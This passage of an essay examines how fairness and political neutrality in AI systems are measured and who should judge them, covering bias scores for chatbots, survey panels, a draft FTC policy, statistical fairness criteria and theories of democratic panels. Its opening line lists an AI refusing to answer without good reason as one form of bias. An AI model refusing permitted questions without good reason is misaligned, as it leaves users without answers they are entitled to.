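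- refusing to answer without good reason.

OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models did well on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. Stray and colleagues also found that charged questions reduced approval. It is encouraging that a model's grades agree with people's reactions here, but OpenAI wrote both the grading rules and the reference answers it used to check the grader.

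OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT is similar, OpenAI's figure allows for bias in up to about one political response in 600. That is still rare, but the estimate depends entirely on how GPT-5 classifies bias. Surveys over a year and a half suggest that people notice leanings such a grader might miss.

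Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot. The website could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or identify the grader. In its own test of Sonnet and Haiku, with a judge from outside Anthropic, the two models passed between 34 and 36 of 36 pairs. That is consistent with Anthropic's score, but a model that failed one pair in 20 would also pass all 36 about 16% of the time. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish well between good models, and a human panel would be more informative.

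Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his were too expensive to run regularly. But Stray and colleagues paid each participant $2.25 or $3.00, a total of $17,000 to $22,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. A large AI company could easily afford this for every major model. Automated tests would still be useful during training, when developers need results within minutes, and developers could use surveys to check that the tests' graders still reflect what people think.

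### When a true answer offends one side

Hall acknowledges that people may find a false answer neutral or a correct one biased. He and his colleagues mostly chose questions on which people can agree about the facts but disagree about values, so readers can infer little from their results about factual questions, such as whether a vaccine works. Hall thinks some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh people's perceptions.

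Balanced approval has the same problem. Suppose one political party has spent a year denying that crime has fallen. An accurate answer might win approval from 30% of that party's supporters and 85% of the other party's, while a vague answer wins 55% from each. Both answers could be on the frontier, in which case only the vague one would meet the definition.

Stray and colleagues reply first that they apply the standard to policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and not to factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. This avoids the clearest counterexamples, but a chatbot has to decide which kind of question it has received, and many people ask both kinds at once. The researchers themselves stress that facts and values are entangled, and suspect that most apparent disputes about facts are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them.

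The researchers also expect approval to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from their opponents and to weak arguments for their own side. This is plausible when each side knows the other's tricks, but approval would not help with a falsehood that both sides believe or that neither can recognise. The researchers call their expectation a hypothesis, and they did not test whether the answers with the most balanced approval were also accurate.

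The participants' comments offer only modest support for it. When people liked a balanced answer, 66% of their comments praised its presentation of both sides, but only 13% mentioned factual accuracy. For default answers that people liked, 24% did. Readers had no sources to check and probably took many claims on trust. A sensible procedure would check the facts first and use a panel to choose among the accurate answers. (Whether approval can make an answer fair in the first place is a philosophical question.)

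Stray would accommodate extreme views more than many people would accept. He thinks a chatbot generally need not keep hedging about the shape of the earth. But if the user is a flat-earther, he thinks it should include the best arguments for a flat earth, because he hopes the arguments for a round one will be more convincing. He and his colleagues would exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, but they worry that excluding people who hold widely shared views would drive those people out of democratic politics. The argument is based on equal respect for people and doesn't assume that their opinions are equally good.

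### Who counts as a side

The 2026 study divided opinion on each issue into two camps. On abortion, one camp wanted it legal in all or most cases and the other wanted it illegal in all or most cases. Someone who would allow it for any reason until 12 weeks and almost never afterwards might not fit well in either camp. An answer could satisfy both camps and still leave out this person's view.

Defining the sides separately for each issue avoids sorting everyone into liberals and conservatives. Most participants did not take the same political side on all four of their issues. Views on labour unions and the death penalty, in particular, often did not follow the usual political divide. A test that only balanced Democrats against Republicans could miss the people who disagreed about those subjects.

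For issues with more than two positions, Stray and colleagues suggest a mathematical method called proportionally representative clustering. If an answer is to cover k positions in a population of n people, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. With five positions, for example, a group needs a fifth of the population. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups, in which case a like-minded minority of 10% would have no guarantee of representation.

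The minority may also be the people with the most at stake, such as transgender athletes or people facing deportation. Stray's first account allowed a position to count because it was "consequential to many people", but the later method selects positions by how many people hold them. (Whether affected people deserve a greater say is a general question about standing.)

A related objection is that treating two sides equally can preserve an existing injustice. Hall similarly fears that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. Stray and colleagues give three replies. Balanced approval gives a smaller side as much weight as a larger one, which often helps less powerful groups. A chatbot that openly favoured the weaker side would probably lose the other side's trust, leaving the two sides with separate sources of information. People also often disagree about which side is weaker.

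The first reply works for many minorities but not for all small groups. On taxing the wealthy, for instance, the smaller side may include most of the people with money and political influence. The second reply is better because it is based on the purpose of neutrality. If that purpose is to give opponents a source they can share, their trust matters even when one side is right. This does not require every AI to be neutral, and the researchers accept that some should argue for a cause.

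Other researchers are less committed to a single definition. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes eight techniques for approximating it. Balanced approval is compatible with this view because it measures how particular people judge an answer and does not require a model to have no viewpoint.

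### A regulator's claim to decide

The US government has proposed a different judge, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is the main federal consumer protection agency. On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement on AI accuracy. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency said companies may break the law if their chatbots' responses reflect "ideological objectives". This could include companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

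The proposal also concerns a conflict between federal and state authorities. Colorado has a law against discrimination by AI systems. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the FTC's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with such laws. The federal government could therefore threaten a company for correcting a disparity that a state told it to correct.

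The concern behind the proposal is reasonable. People cannot see how a company has trained its chatbot, and if the company promises neutral answers while secretly favouring one party, it misleads them. The FTC could require the company to keep its promise without deciding which political answers are correct. Surveys like Stray and colleagues' could provide evidence by showing whether a chatbot advertised as neutral seems fair to both sides.

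Treating steering itself as the offence is much harder. Developers steer every chatbot when they choose its training data, reward some answers and write its instructions. The balanced answers that both sides liked in the 2026 study came from very detailed instructions, while most of the default answers leaned liberal. Anyone writing a rule against steering would therefore need to identify the unsteered answer that the company should have kept, and there may be no such answer. They would also need to distinguish corrections that hide the truth from those that remove an error, such as a stereotype.

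Critics have concentrated on the government's role. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to withdraw the statement and return to protecting consumers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also filed objections, so the opposition does not come only from the left. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the plan to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit advertisements for sugary food on children's television, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

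Hall had seen this danger in the White House's earlier demand for AI free from ideological bias. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he notes that the demand came with no guidance on how to measure such bias or avoid censorship. But he is also uneasy that technology executives now in effect choose their models' politics. A panel of political opponents can judge the answers without giving officials or executives the power to define fairness, although someone still has to choose the questions and the sides.

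Comments on the FTC's draft were due by 31 July 2026, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). The agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC intends to apply an existing law, and a company could still ask a court to decide whether its chatbot deceived anyone.

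## Is fairness a human value judgement?

People who support stakeholder panels often say that fairness is a human value judgement, so humans should decide what is fair. This runs together three claims:

- Choosing a fairness measure requires values.
- Fairness is nothing more than what people judge it to be.
- People should therefore decide what is fair by panel.

Someone can accept that choosing a measure of fairness requires values without accepting that people's approval makes the choice right, or that a panel should make it. For example, a hospital that screens for cancer has to choose how suspicious a scan must look before a doctor orders a biopsy. A low threshold leads to needless biopsies and a high one to missed tumours, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is, which is a question of value. But a hospital that sent everyone for a biopsy would have chosen badly, even if all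 its staff approved. It is also still an open question whether doctors, patients, a health ministry or a panel should set the threshold.

### What conflicting measures prove

The usual argument that values are needed is that the fairness measures are incompatible when base rates differ. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and arithmetic cannot settle that choice. It requires a view about which mistakes matter most, and to whom. Amsterdam chose the false positive share based on such a view.

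This argument assumes that all the conflicting measures are real requirements of fairness. When two thermometers disagree, at least one is faulty, and their disagreement doesn't make temperature a matter of values. If philosophers showed that only one measure is relevant to fairness, the conflict between the measures would disappear too. Hedden (2021) comes close to arguing this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He examines eleven statistical criteria and concludes that ten are not necessary for a fair prediction.

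He keeps one criterion, calibration within groups, though he qualifies it with "perhaps". It applies to systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. In every group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 should turn out to be true cases, and likewise for every other score. This is a strict requirement, but it doesn't guarantee equal false discovery rates, because those combine everyone above the threshold.

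### People, coins and rooms

Hedden imagines a population in which each person receives a biased coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B. A program has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each coin's label as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

Hedden considers this program perfectly fair because it doesn't take rooms into account, it uses exactly the right information, and no other program could be expected to predict as well. In his example, each room holds 20 people, and the coins land heads as often as their labels imply.

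| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predicted heads (share flagged) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False positive share | 3 of 20 (15%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False discovery rate | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| True cases missed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

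The scores are calibrated in both rooms. In room A, for example, 9 of the 12 people who score 0.75 get heads. But the program does worse for room B on every kind of error in the table, and it violates all ten of the other criteria. The false positive share also differs, though it is not one of Hedden's eleven criteria. The program does worse for room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Unequal base rates cannot be the cause, because the two rooms have the same base rate.

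One could bring the false positive rates closer together by making the program worse. If it also predicted heads for one of the people in room A whose coins are labeled 0.125, the expected number of false positives there would rise from 3 to almost 4, without helping anyone in room B.

If the program is fair, this single counterexample proves that none of the criteria it violates are necessary for fairness. Hedden's argument concerns predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something else is wrong. He also thinks there can be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm whose use has bad consequences, although he would often prefer to change something other than the algorithm. He compares this to a congestion charge that places a heavy burden on poorer drivers. A city might do better to keep the charge and cut poorer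 people's taxes.

Hedden's argument therefore changes where the value judgement is made. A city with perfectly calibrated scores must still decide how high a score should be before it sends an investigator to someone's home. His argument also starts from the value judgement that the coin program is fair. Hardly anyone would dispute this, and he gives reasons for it, so a value judgement need not be arbitrary.

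### Scores built from other people

A label giving a coin's chance of landing heads describes that coin, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Nobody can release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so the developers of COMPAS used data on thousands of other defendants. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that this difference matters morally because we should treat people as individuals. A driver who pays more for insurance because of her own accidents has less to complain about than one who pays more because other people her age drive badly.

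Other considerations can outweigh the principle. An emergency doctor may rely on statistics about a patient's group if this makes the patient more likely to live. But Viganò and colleagues think predictions based on other people's data always need a justification, which may have to include spreading the harm of mistakes proportionately between groups. If so, equal error rates or some other measure could be necessary for such predictions, even though the coin program violates that measure.

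Amsterdam's welfare model, the West Midlands police tools and the credit model all learned from other people's records, so the reply applies to the systems that matter most here. However, it establishes only a possibility, and Viganò and colleagues do not say which measure is necessary. The remedy also would not resolve the driver's objection, because an insurer that equalised its error rates between age groups would still be judging her by other people's accidents.

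Hedden also gives a version of his example without coins. An algorithm's scores match each person's real probability of defaulting on a loan, and the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how anyone has been treated unfairly because of their room.

A better reply is that race and sex are not like the rooms in Hedden's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several philosophers who argue this. David Grant points out that living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so a poor person who would repay has trouble proving it. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that past injustice can give us a reason to care when a model works less well for a disadvantaged group. Hedden agrees that his rooms have no history of oppression, but says a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic.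 He is right that a criterion cannot be necessary in every possible case if it fails in one, but it might still be necessary wherever groups have a history of unequal treatment, which is the situation most real panels face.

Calibration has problems too. Its defenders usually say that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 200 welfare applicants all receive a score of 0.5, and the true cases among them are distributed as follows:

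| True cases | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Non-Dutch | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The score is calibrated by nationality and by sex, but 60% of the Dutch men with this score are true cases, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch men. If the city corrected this, someone could divide the applicants again by age. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of only the people it gets wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias.

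Whoever assesses a system has to decide which groups matter, which is a value judgement even if there is only one correct measure of fairness. Fairness also depends on what the prediction is used for. A higher false positive rate for Black prisoners looks unfair if a flag keeps people in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the whole debate about making algorithms fair focuses on the wrong thing, because their statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". If he is right, a panel that asks what will happen to applicants is asking a better question than one that only compares measures.

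### What a panel does when it calls a system unfair

Suppose a panel votes nine to three that a welfare algorithm is unfair to honest migrants. Philosophers disagree about what kind of statement that verdict is.

Moral realists think there are facts about fairness that do not depend on what anyone believes. On this view, a panel's verdict is a finding about those facts, and it could be wrong even if all twelve members agreed. If nine of the twelve judge an algorithm unfair and they are right, it was unfair before they met and would have been unfair even if they had voted the other way.

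Constructivists also think there are facts about fairness, but believe that people make them. In one version, an arrangement is fair if people would accept it after reasoning impartially with the relevant information. The panel may be trying to work out what such people would accept, or it may be part of the process that determines what is fair. In either case it can fail, for example if the city shows it only the false discovery rate.

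For an expressivist, a panel that calls the algorithm unfair is expressing disapproval and inviting others to share it, not describing the algorithm. Many expressivists still try to explain how such a judgement can be mistaken. Someone who condemns the algorithm for using nationality, and then learns that it doesn't, has good reason to change her attitude. She can also admit that her present attitudes might not survive further reflection.

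None of these views implies that the algorithm is unfair simply because the panel thinks so. That is a cruder view, usually called subjectivism, and it has strange results. If a second panel found the algorithm fair for the same applicants, both panels would be right and they would not be disagreeing. A panel that changed its mind could never say that it had been wrong. Telling an undecided member that whatever the panel concludes will be true would not help her decide, because she would still have to think about the applicants.

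### The argument from disagreement

People who think fairness is only opinion usually point to how much we disagree about it. They argue that if there were facts about fairness, careful thought should lead people to agree, and it often doesn't.

Many of the disagreements in the earlier cases had more ordinary causes. Openresearch.amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports disagreed about what the Amsterdam pilot had found. A member of one of the credit teams had not fully understood a fairness measure until the group discussed it. Other participants may have favoured rules that suited them. Ignorance and self-interest also lead people to disagree about plain matters of fact, so these disagreements don't show whether fairness is factual.

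Other disagreements did look like conflicts of value, such as the one in the credit studies over whether a lender may judge what people borrow for. A realist can reply that one side is mistaken, or that an afternoon is too short to settle the matter. But philosophers have disagreed for centuries, so the realist must explain why these facts are so hard to see. The expressivist has a simpler explanation, that people's attitudes differ. This counts in favour of expressivism, but it does not support the view that whatever people judge to be fair is fair.

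There may also be facts about fairness that don't settle every question. Two people who agree that a lender must not reject every foreign worker might disagree about whether to allow a gap of four percentage points or five, and perhaps neither is wrong. Agreement is not much better evidence than disagreement, since a panel can be unanimous because its members all share a prejudice.

### Fairness as the satisfaction of claims

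A panel can clearly be mistaken about fairness on the account in the philosopher John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990). Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* quotes the essay's central principle: "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A claim is a reason to give somebody a good because of a duty owed to that person. Broome's examples are needs, general rights and debts of gratitude. In the Pittsburgh case, a pantry whose clients are hungry has a claim to donated food. A short drive is also a reason to choose a pantry, but it isn't a claim, since nobody owes food to a pantry for being nearby.

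Suppose a van brings 200 meals to two food pantries, one serving 300 hungry people and the other 100, and each pantry's claim depends only on how many people it serves. Fairness requires giving 150 meals to the larger pantry and 50 to the smaller, which feeds half the people at each. A panel might vote unanimously for 100 each because an equal split sounds fair. The panel would be wrong, since the smaller pantry could then feed everyone while the larger could feed only a third of its clients.

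Some goods cannot be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital that gave it to neither would be treating them fairly. Broome accepts this, as *Treating Broome Fairly* notes, because he thinks fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Wasting the kidney would still be wrong because claims ought to be satisfied. He recommends a lottery in which each patient's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The fairest option is thus not always the best, so a panel asked which system to use has more to consider than fairness.

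Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, applies Broome's idea of fairness to the conflicting fairness measures. He argues that many of them share this idea and differ only about what gives someone a claim. For instance, someone who thinks an honest welfare applicant has a claim to be left alone because she is honest would naturally compare honest applicants across groups, using the false positive rate. Someone who bases claims on the evidence available to the city might instead compare people whom the system has flagged. So panel members who struggle to say which formula they prefer may find it easier to discuss what the city owes to applicants.

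Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that a group's error rate is not the same as the chance that each member faces. In the invented city, the system wrongly flags 10 of the 60 honest people in group A, or 16.7%. A typical program always gives the same answer for the same data, so once those 60 people had applied, it was already certain which 10 would be flagged. The 16.7% rate describes an applicant's chance only for someone who knows nothing about her except that she is honest and in group A. Equal error rates therefore do not give people the equal chances that a kidney lottery does.

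Castro suggests asking whether a person's result would have been different if they had belonged to another group. A lottery can be fair even if the laws of physics fix the winner in advance, as long as nobody has rigged it for a friend. Applying Castro's test to a law school that predicts applicants' first-year grades would mean tracing how race and gender affected their earlier grades and test scores. The credit studies changed only an applicant's recorded gender, which is a much easier test for a system to pass.

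Broome's principle cannot settle every dispute, because he gives no general theory of what creates a claim. Castro adds that the usual measures compare people with similar claims, but real applicants' claims often differ in strength. A panel that accepts the principle still has to judge how strong each claim is, and it may judge wrongly.

### A trial or a lottery

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described three ways a procedure can relate to a just outcome. Two people who want to share a cake equally can have one cut it and the other choose. This is perfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard (equal slices) and a sure way to meet it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the court should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no trial guarantees this. A fair lottery is pure procedural justice, because there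 is no independent standard for who should win, and any result of a fair draw is fair.

Checking whether a system meets a chosen fairness measure on a given set of records doesn't require a panel, because anyone who counts correctly will get the right answer. Judging whether the system treats people fairly is more like a trial, where the verdict can be wrong. Panel members give reasons that concern applicants, such as what an investigation does to an honest family. Those reasons would be just as good or bad if the vote went the other way, so the panel's verdict is evidence of fairness rather than what makes the system fair.

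When several options are equally fair, a panel can pick one, as a lottery would, which is a much smaller role than deciding what fairness is. If a tolerance of four points is as fair as one of five, or two pantries have equal claims, a fair vote is a good way to decide, and the losers have no further grounds for complaint.

Balanced approval, the standard for political answers, also resembles a lottery in one respect. It defines neutrality by the two sides' approval, so they cannot be collectively mistaken about which answer is neutral, apart from errors in the survey. This suits neutrality, which is meant to give opponents something they can both accept. It would not work as a definition of fairness, because both sides might approve of an answer that slandered a third group.

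Political theorists have a similar dispute about democracy. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) contrasts people who value democracy for finding the right answer with people who think an answer is right because it came from a correct procedure. When there are only two options, both camps usually recommend a majority vote.

### How much evidence a majority gives

If a panel's verdict is evidence, its strength depends on how many members the panel has and how reliable they are. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and as the group grows, its chance of being right approaches 100%.

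If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. List and Goodin give figures for larger groups, and the bottom row of the table below follows from theirs by symmetry.

| Each member is right | 11 members | 51 members | 101 members |
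|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 51% of the time | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| 40% of the time | 24.7% | 7.4% | 2.1% |

A large panel can make up for its members' lack of expertise. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time, which is better than 11 lay people who are each right 60% of the time, but worse than 51 of them. However, if the members of a large panel are usually wrong, their majority verdict is almost certain to be wrong. Members could easily be wrong this often if they share a prejudice about the people the system affects.

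A large majority does not show whether a panel's members are good at finding the truth. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) points out that if a large group votes 60 to 40, its members may have been right 60% of the time or only 40%. The paper also describes a hypothetical vote on a racial issue that splits 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% Black. The voters may be very good at finding the truth, but it is more natural to suspect that they voted by race. Likewise, if a panel of 40 approves a welfare algorithm by 38 votes to 2, it is worth checking whether the two who voted against it were the panel's only welfare recipients.

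The assumption that members judge independently is even harder to meet. A secret ballot stops them copying one another, but it cannot undo the effect of a misleading briefing that they have all read. Suppose the briefing is sound 80% of the time, and each member is right 70% of the time when it is sound but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, each member is right 62% of the time. If their judgements were independent, a panel of 101 would be right about 99% of the time. But a panel that shared this briefing would nearly always be wrong when the briefing was misleading, so it would be right only about 80% of the time, even with another thousand members.

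*Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a more realistic jury theorem, in which even an enormous group can be no better than the evidence and influences its members share. For example, adding members to the West Midlands committee would not have uncovered the coding errors in the violence model. A panel would gain more from a second briefing by the system's critics or an independent check of the figures.

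Discussion gives panel members more sources in common, which makes their mistakes more alike, but it also lets them learn from one another. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that discussion usually improves people's judgement, though a bad opinion leader can make it worse. A sensible compromise is for the panel to discuss the system and then vote secretly.

Panels often choose among more than two options. If each member of a 51-person panel has a 40% chance of choosing the best of three fairness measures, and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the others, the best measure gets more votes than either of the others about 60% of the time. List and Goodin show that this chance rises towards 100% as the panel grows, even though each member is usually wrong.

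Panel members may also be answering different questions. In Amsterdam, Anke van der Vliet asked whether the algorithm would benefit her. If everyone on a panel voted on that basis, the majority vote would be good evidence of whether the system benefited most members, but little evidence of whether it was fair to the rest.

Finally, the theorem applies only if a correct answer exists before the vote. Realists think one does. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a constructivist can also use the theorem, as long as society has settled what is fair before the panel meets. For an expressivist, the theorem applies most clearly to the factual parts of a panel's work, such as judging whether investigators will treat a flag as proof of fraud.

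### What legitimacy requires

Even a panel that was nearly always right might have no business deciding. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as binding, including people who think it is wrong. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge political questions better than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. Nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the better judges are, so the people left out could rightly object. The same objection is open to welfare applicants if three experts choose a fairness measure for them, however good the experts' record. (Who should have a place on a panel is the subject of the next section.)

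List and Goodin describe what supporters of democratic procedures have demanded of them. There should be no intimidation or corruption, and the right to take part should be broad. Everyone should know the rules and be able to see how votes become a decision. People should have a chance to exchange reasons before they vote, and those affected by the decision should be heard. The procedure must also be workable at an acceptable cost.

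Most of the earlier panels met only some of these conditions. Amsterdam listened to welfare recipients, but the elected city council voted too late to affect the outcome. OpenAI published its survey results but chose between proposals in private. The borrowers in the credit studies exchanged reasons and knew the rules, but nobody had authorised them to decide for other borrowers.

A decision can meet these conditions and still be unfair. For example, a properly elected council can adopt an unfair algorithm, which gives people a reason to change the decision by lawful means. A company can also impose a fair algorithm without giving anyone a chance to discuss it. People can then reasonably ask for a say, even if they would have chosen the same algorithm.

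### Rights that a panel cannot vote away

A legitimate panel does not have authority over every question, because some concern rights that people hold against majorities. If a panel of borrowers voted unanimously to let a bank reject loan applicants for being women, the bank would still be bound by laws against sex discrimination. The women who applied would not have waived their rights, and the panel could not waive them on their behalf.

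Some of these rights don't depend on how others are treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness notes that in US constitutional law, people usually rely on the equal protection clause to complain that the government treated them worse than others, and on the due process clause to complain that it did not treat them as it should, whatever it did to others. A panel that compares error rates addresses only the first complaint. If a city stopped people's benefits without letting them challenge the decision, they could object even if it did this to every group at the same rate.

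Many legal systems also restrict indirect discrimination, in which a policy places a disproportionate burden on a group without singling it out. Such a policy can be lawful if its justification meets a legal standard. A panel can say whether it finds an organisation's reasons convincing, but the policy must still meet that standard even if the panel approves.

The law may also rule out a remedy that a panel considers fair. If a wrongful flag does more harm to people in one racial group, a panel might want a higher threshold for flagging people in that group, and some philosophers defend this. But this treats people differently because of their race, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. The panel would need legal advice before recommending such a threshold, but could still argue that the law should change.

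A panel has plenty to decide within these limits, since a system can be lawful and still unfair. The West Midlands committee, for example, could object to using stop-and-search records without showing that doing so was illegal.

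## Whose values count

A panel can stay within the law and still consist of the wrong people. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) examines proposals to make AI act on the combined ethical views of society, and argues that anyone who tries this must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them into one result (aggregation).

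Baum mainly argues that someone has to make these decisions before the process starts. An AI cannot start learning society's values until someone has chosen whom it learns from, so a developer cannot stay neutral by letting it learn them. For example, a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers may get them home sooner and pollute more. People outside the car have no say in this, even if its designers never saw the choice as an ethical one.

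Baum concludes that consulting the public can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. He is right that a panel's organisers still have to make ethical judgements. But the reduction is worthwhile because a city that chooses a panel's members has less control over the result than one that chooses the fairness measure itself.

### A group cannot vote on its own membership

Suppose a city wants "the people" to decide whether it should use a welfare algorithm. Residents could vote on whether to leave the decision to welfare recipients, but someone would first have to decide that residents may vote on that. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, because a group cannot vote on its own membership unless it already has members. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which began in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

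In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that this regress is harmless. It would matter only if a democratic decision required its rules to be chosen democratically, and the rules for choosing those rules, and so on forever. No decision could meet that requirement, because nobody can hold infinitely many votes. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, guarantees everyone a fair chance to argue and vote. If the people then discuss a question and agree on it unanimously, their decision is democratic, even if they would have voted against the monarch's rule.

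Organisers, such as a police commissioner, can therefore set up a panel without first holding a vote on who should sit on it. But they still need a good reason for choosing its members, and that reason may depend on the panel's purpose. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that theorists should settle three questions together: who decides, which issues they decide, and where the decisions apply. Welfare applicants have an obvious claim to help set the threshold for an investigation. If the panel can also decide how much the city spends on welfare, taxpayers have a claim too.

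### Everyone a decision could affect

A popular answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of this principle in 2007, and Lagerspetz explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) why Goodin thought the narrower versions fail.

A city might have to choose between an algorithm that would wrongly flag mostly self-employed applicants and one that would wrongly flag mostly parents. If only the people who end up worse off may vote, the city cannot tell who the voters are until it knows the result. It makes more sense to include both groups, because the decision could harm either. But the city could also spend the money on cycle paths or foreign aid, so the decision could affect cyclists and people abroad as well. Goodin accepted this implication and wrote that, ideally, nearly everyone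 alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was not feasible and suggested looking for arrangements that come close.

Lagerspetz objects that the principle then loses its purpose. People wanted to use it to decide where to draw boundaries, but it implies that ideally there should be none. It also doesn't show which practical arrangement comes closest to that ideal. For example, if the whole world cannot vote on a city's algorithm, it doesn't follow that the whole country should.

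Goodin also thought that including too many people did no harm. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others vote too, the million have no interest in the result, so their votes should be random and cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people also vote out of prejudice, or because they have opinions about how others should live. If only 50.1% of the million vote against the thousand, they create a margin of 2,000 votes, which the thousand cannot overcome. Even random votes do not cancel exactly. If the million voted by tossing coins, a unanimous thousand would still lose about one time in six.

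Goodin's argument is more persuasive about people who live far away. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that living close together mattered only because neighbours used to have the most frequent, deep and wide-ranging dealings with each other. Now that a state's decisions affect many people abroad, he thinks those people might vote on the kinds of law that affect them. By the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot has users in a hundred countries can hardly justify consulting only Americans. People abroad would still need no say in how the company follows American election law.

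Another principle would include everyone who has to obey a rule, whether or not it affects them much. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither principle suits every decision. That seems right for AI, where a welfare applicant is subject to a government's authority but a chatbot user is not.

### Unequal stakes

The all-affected principle usually gives people equal votes, even if a decision could ruin one person and barely inconvenience another. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects them. In the paper's example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses what matters most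 to them. If the person with the most at stake has over half the voting weight each time, all three proposals pass.

On a panel of 40 with two welfare recipients, the recipients would need 19 votes each to match the other 38 members combined. This would stop members with little at stake from outvoting them, but whoever chose that weight would have to justify it.

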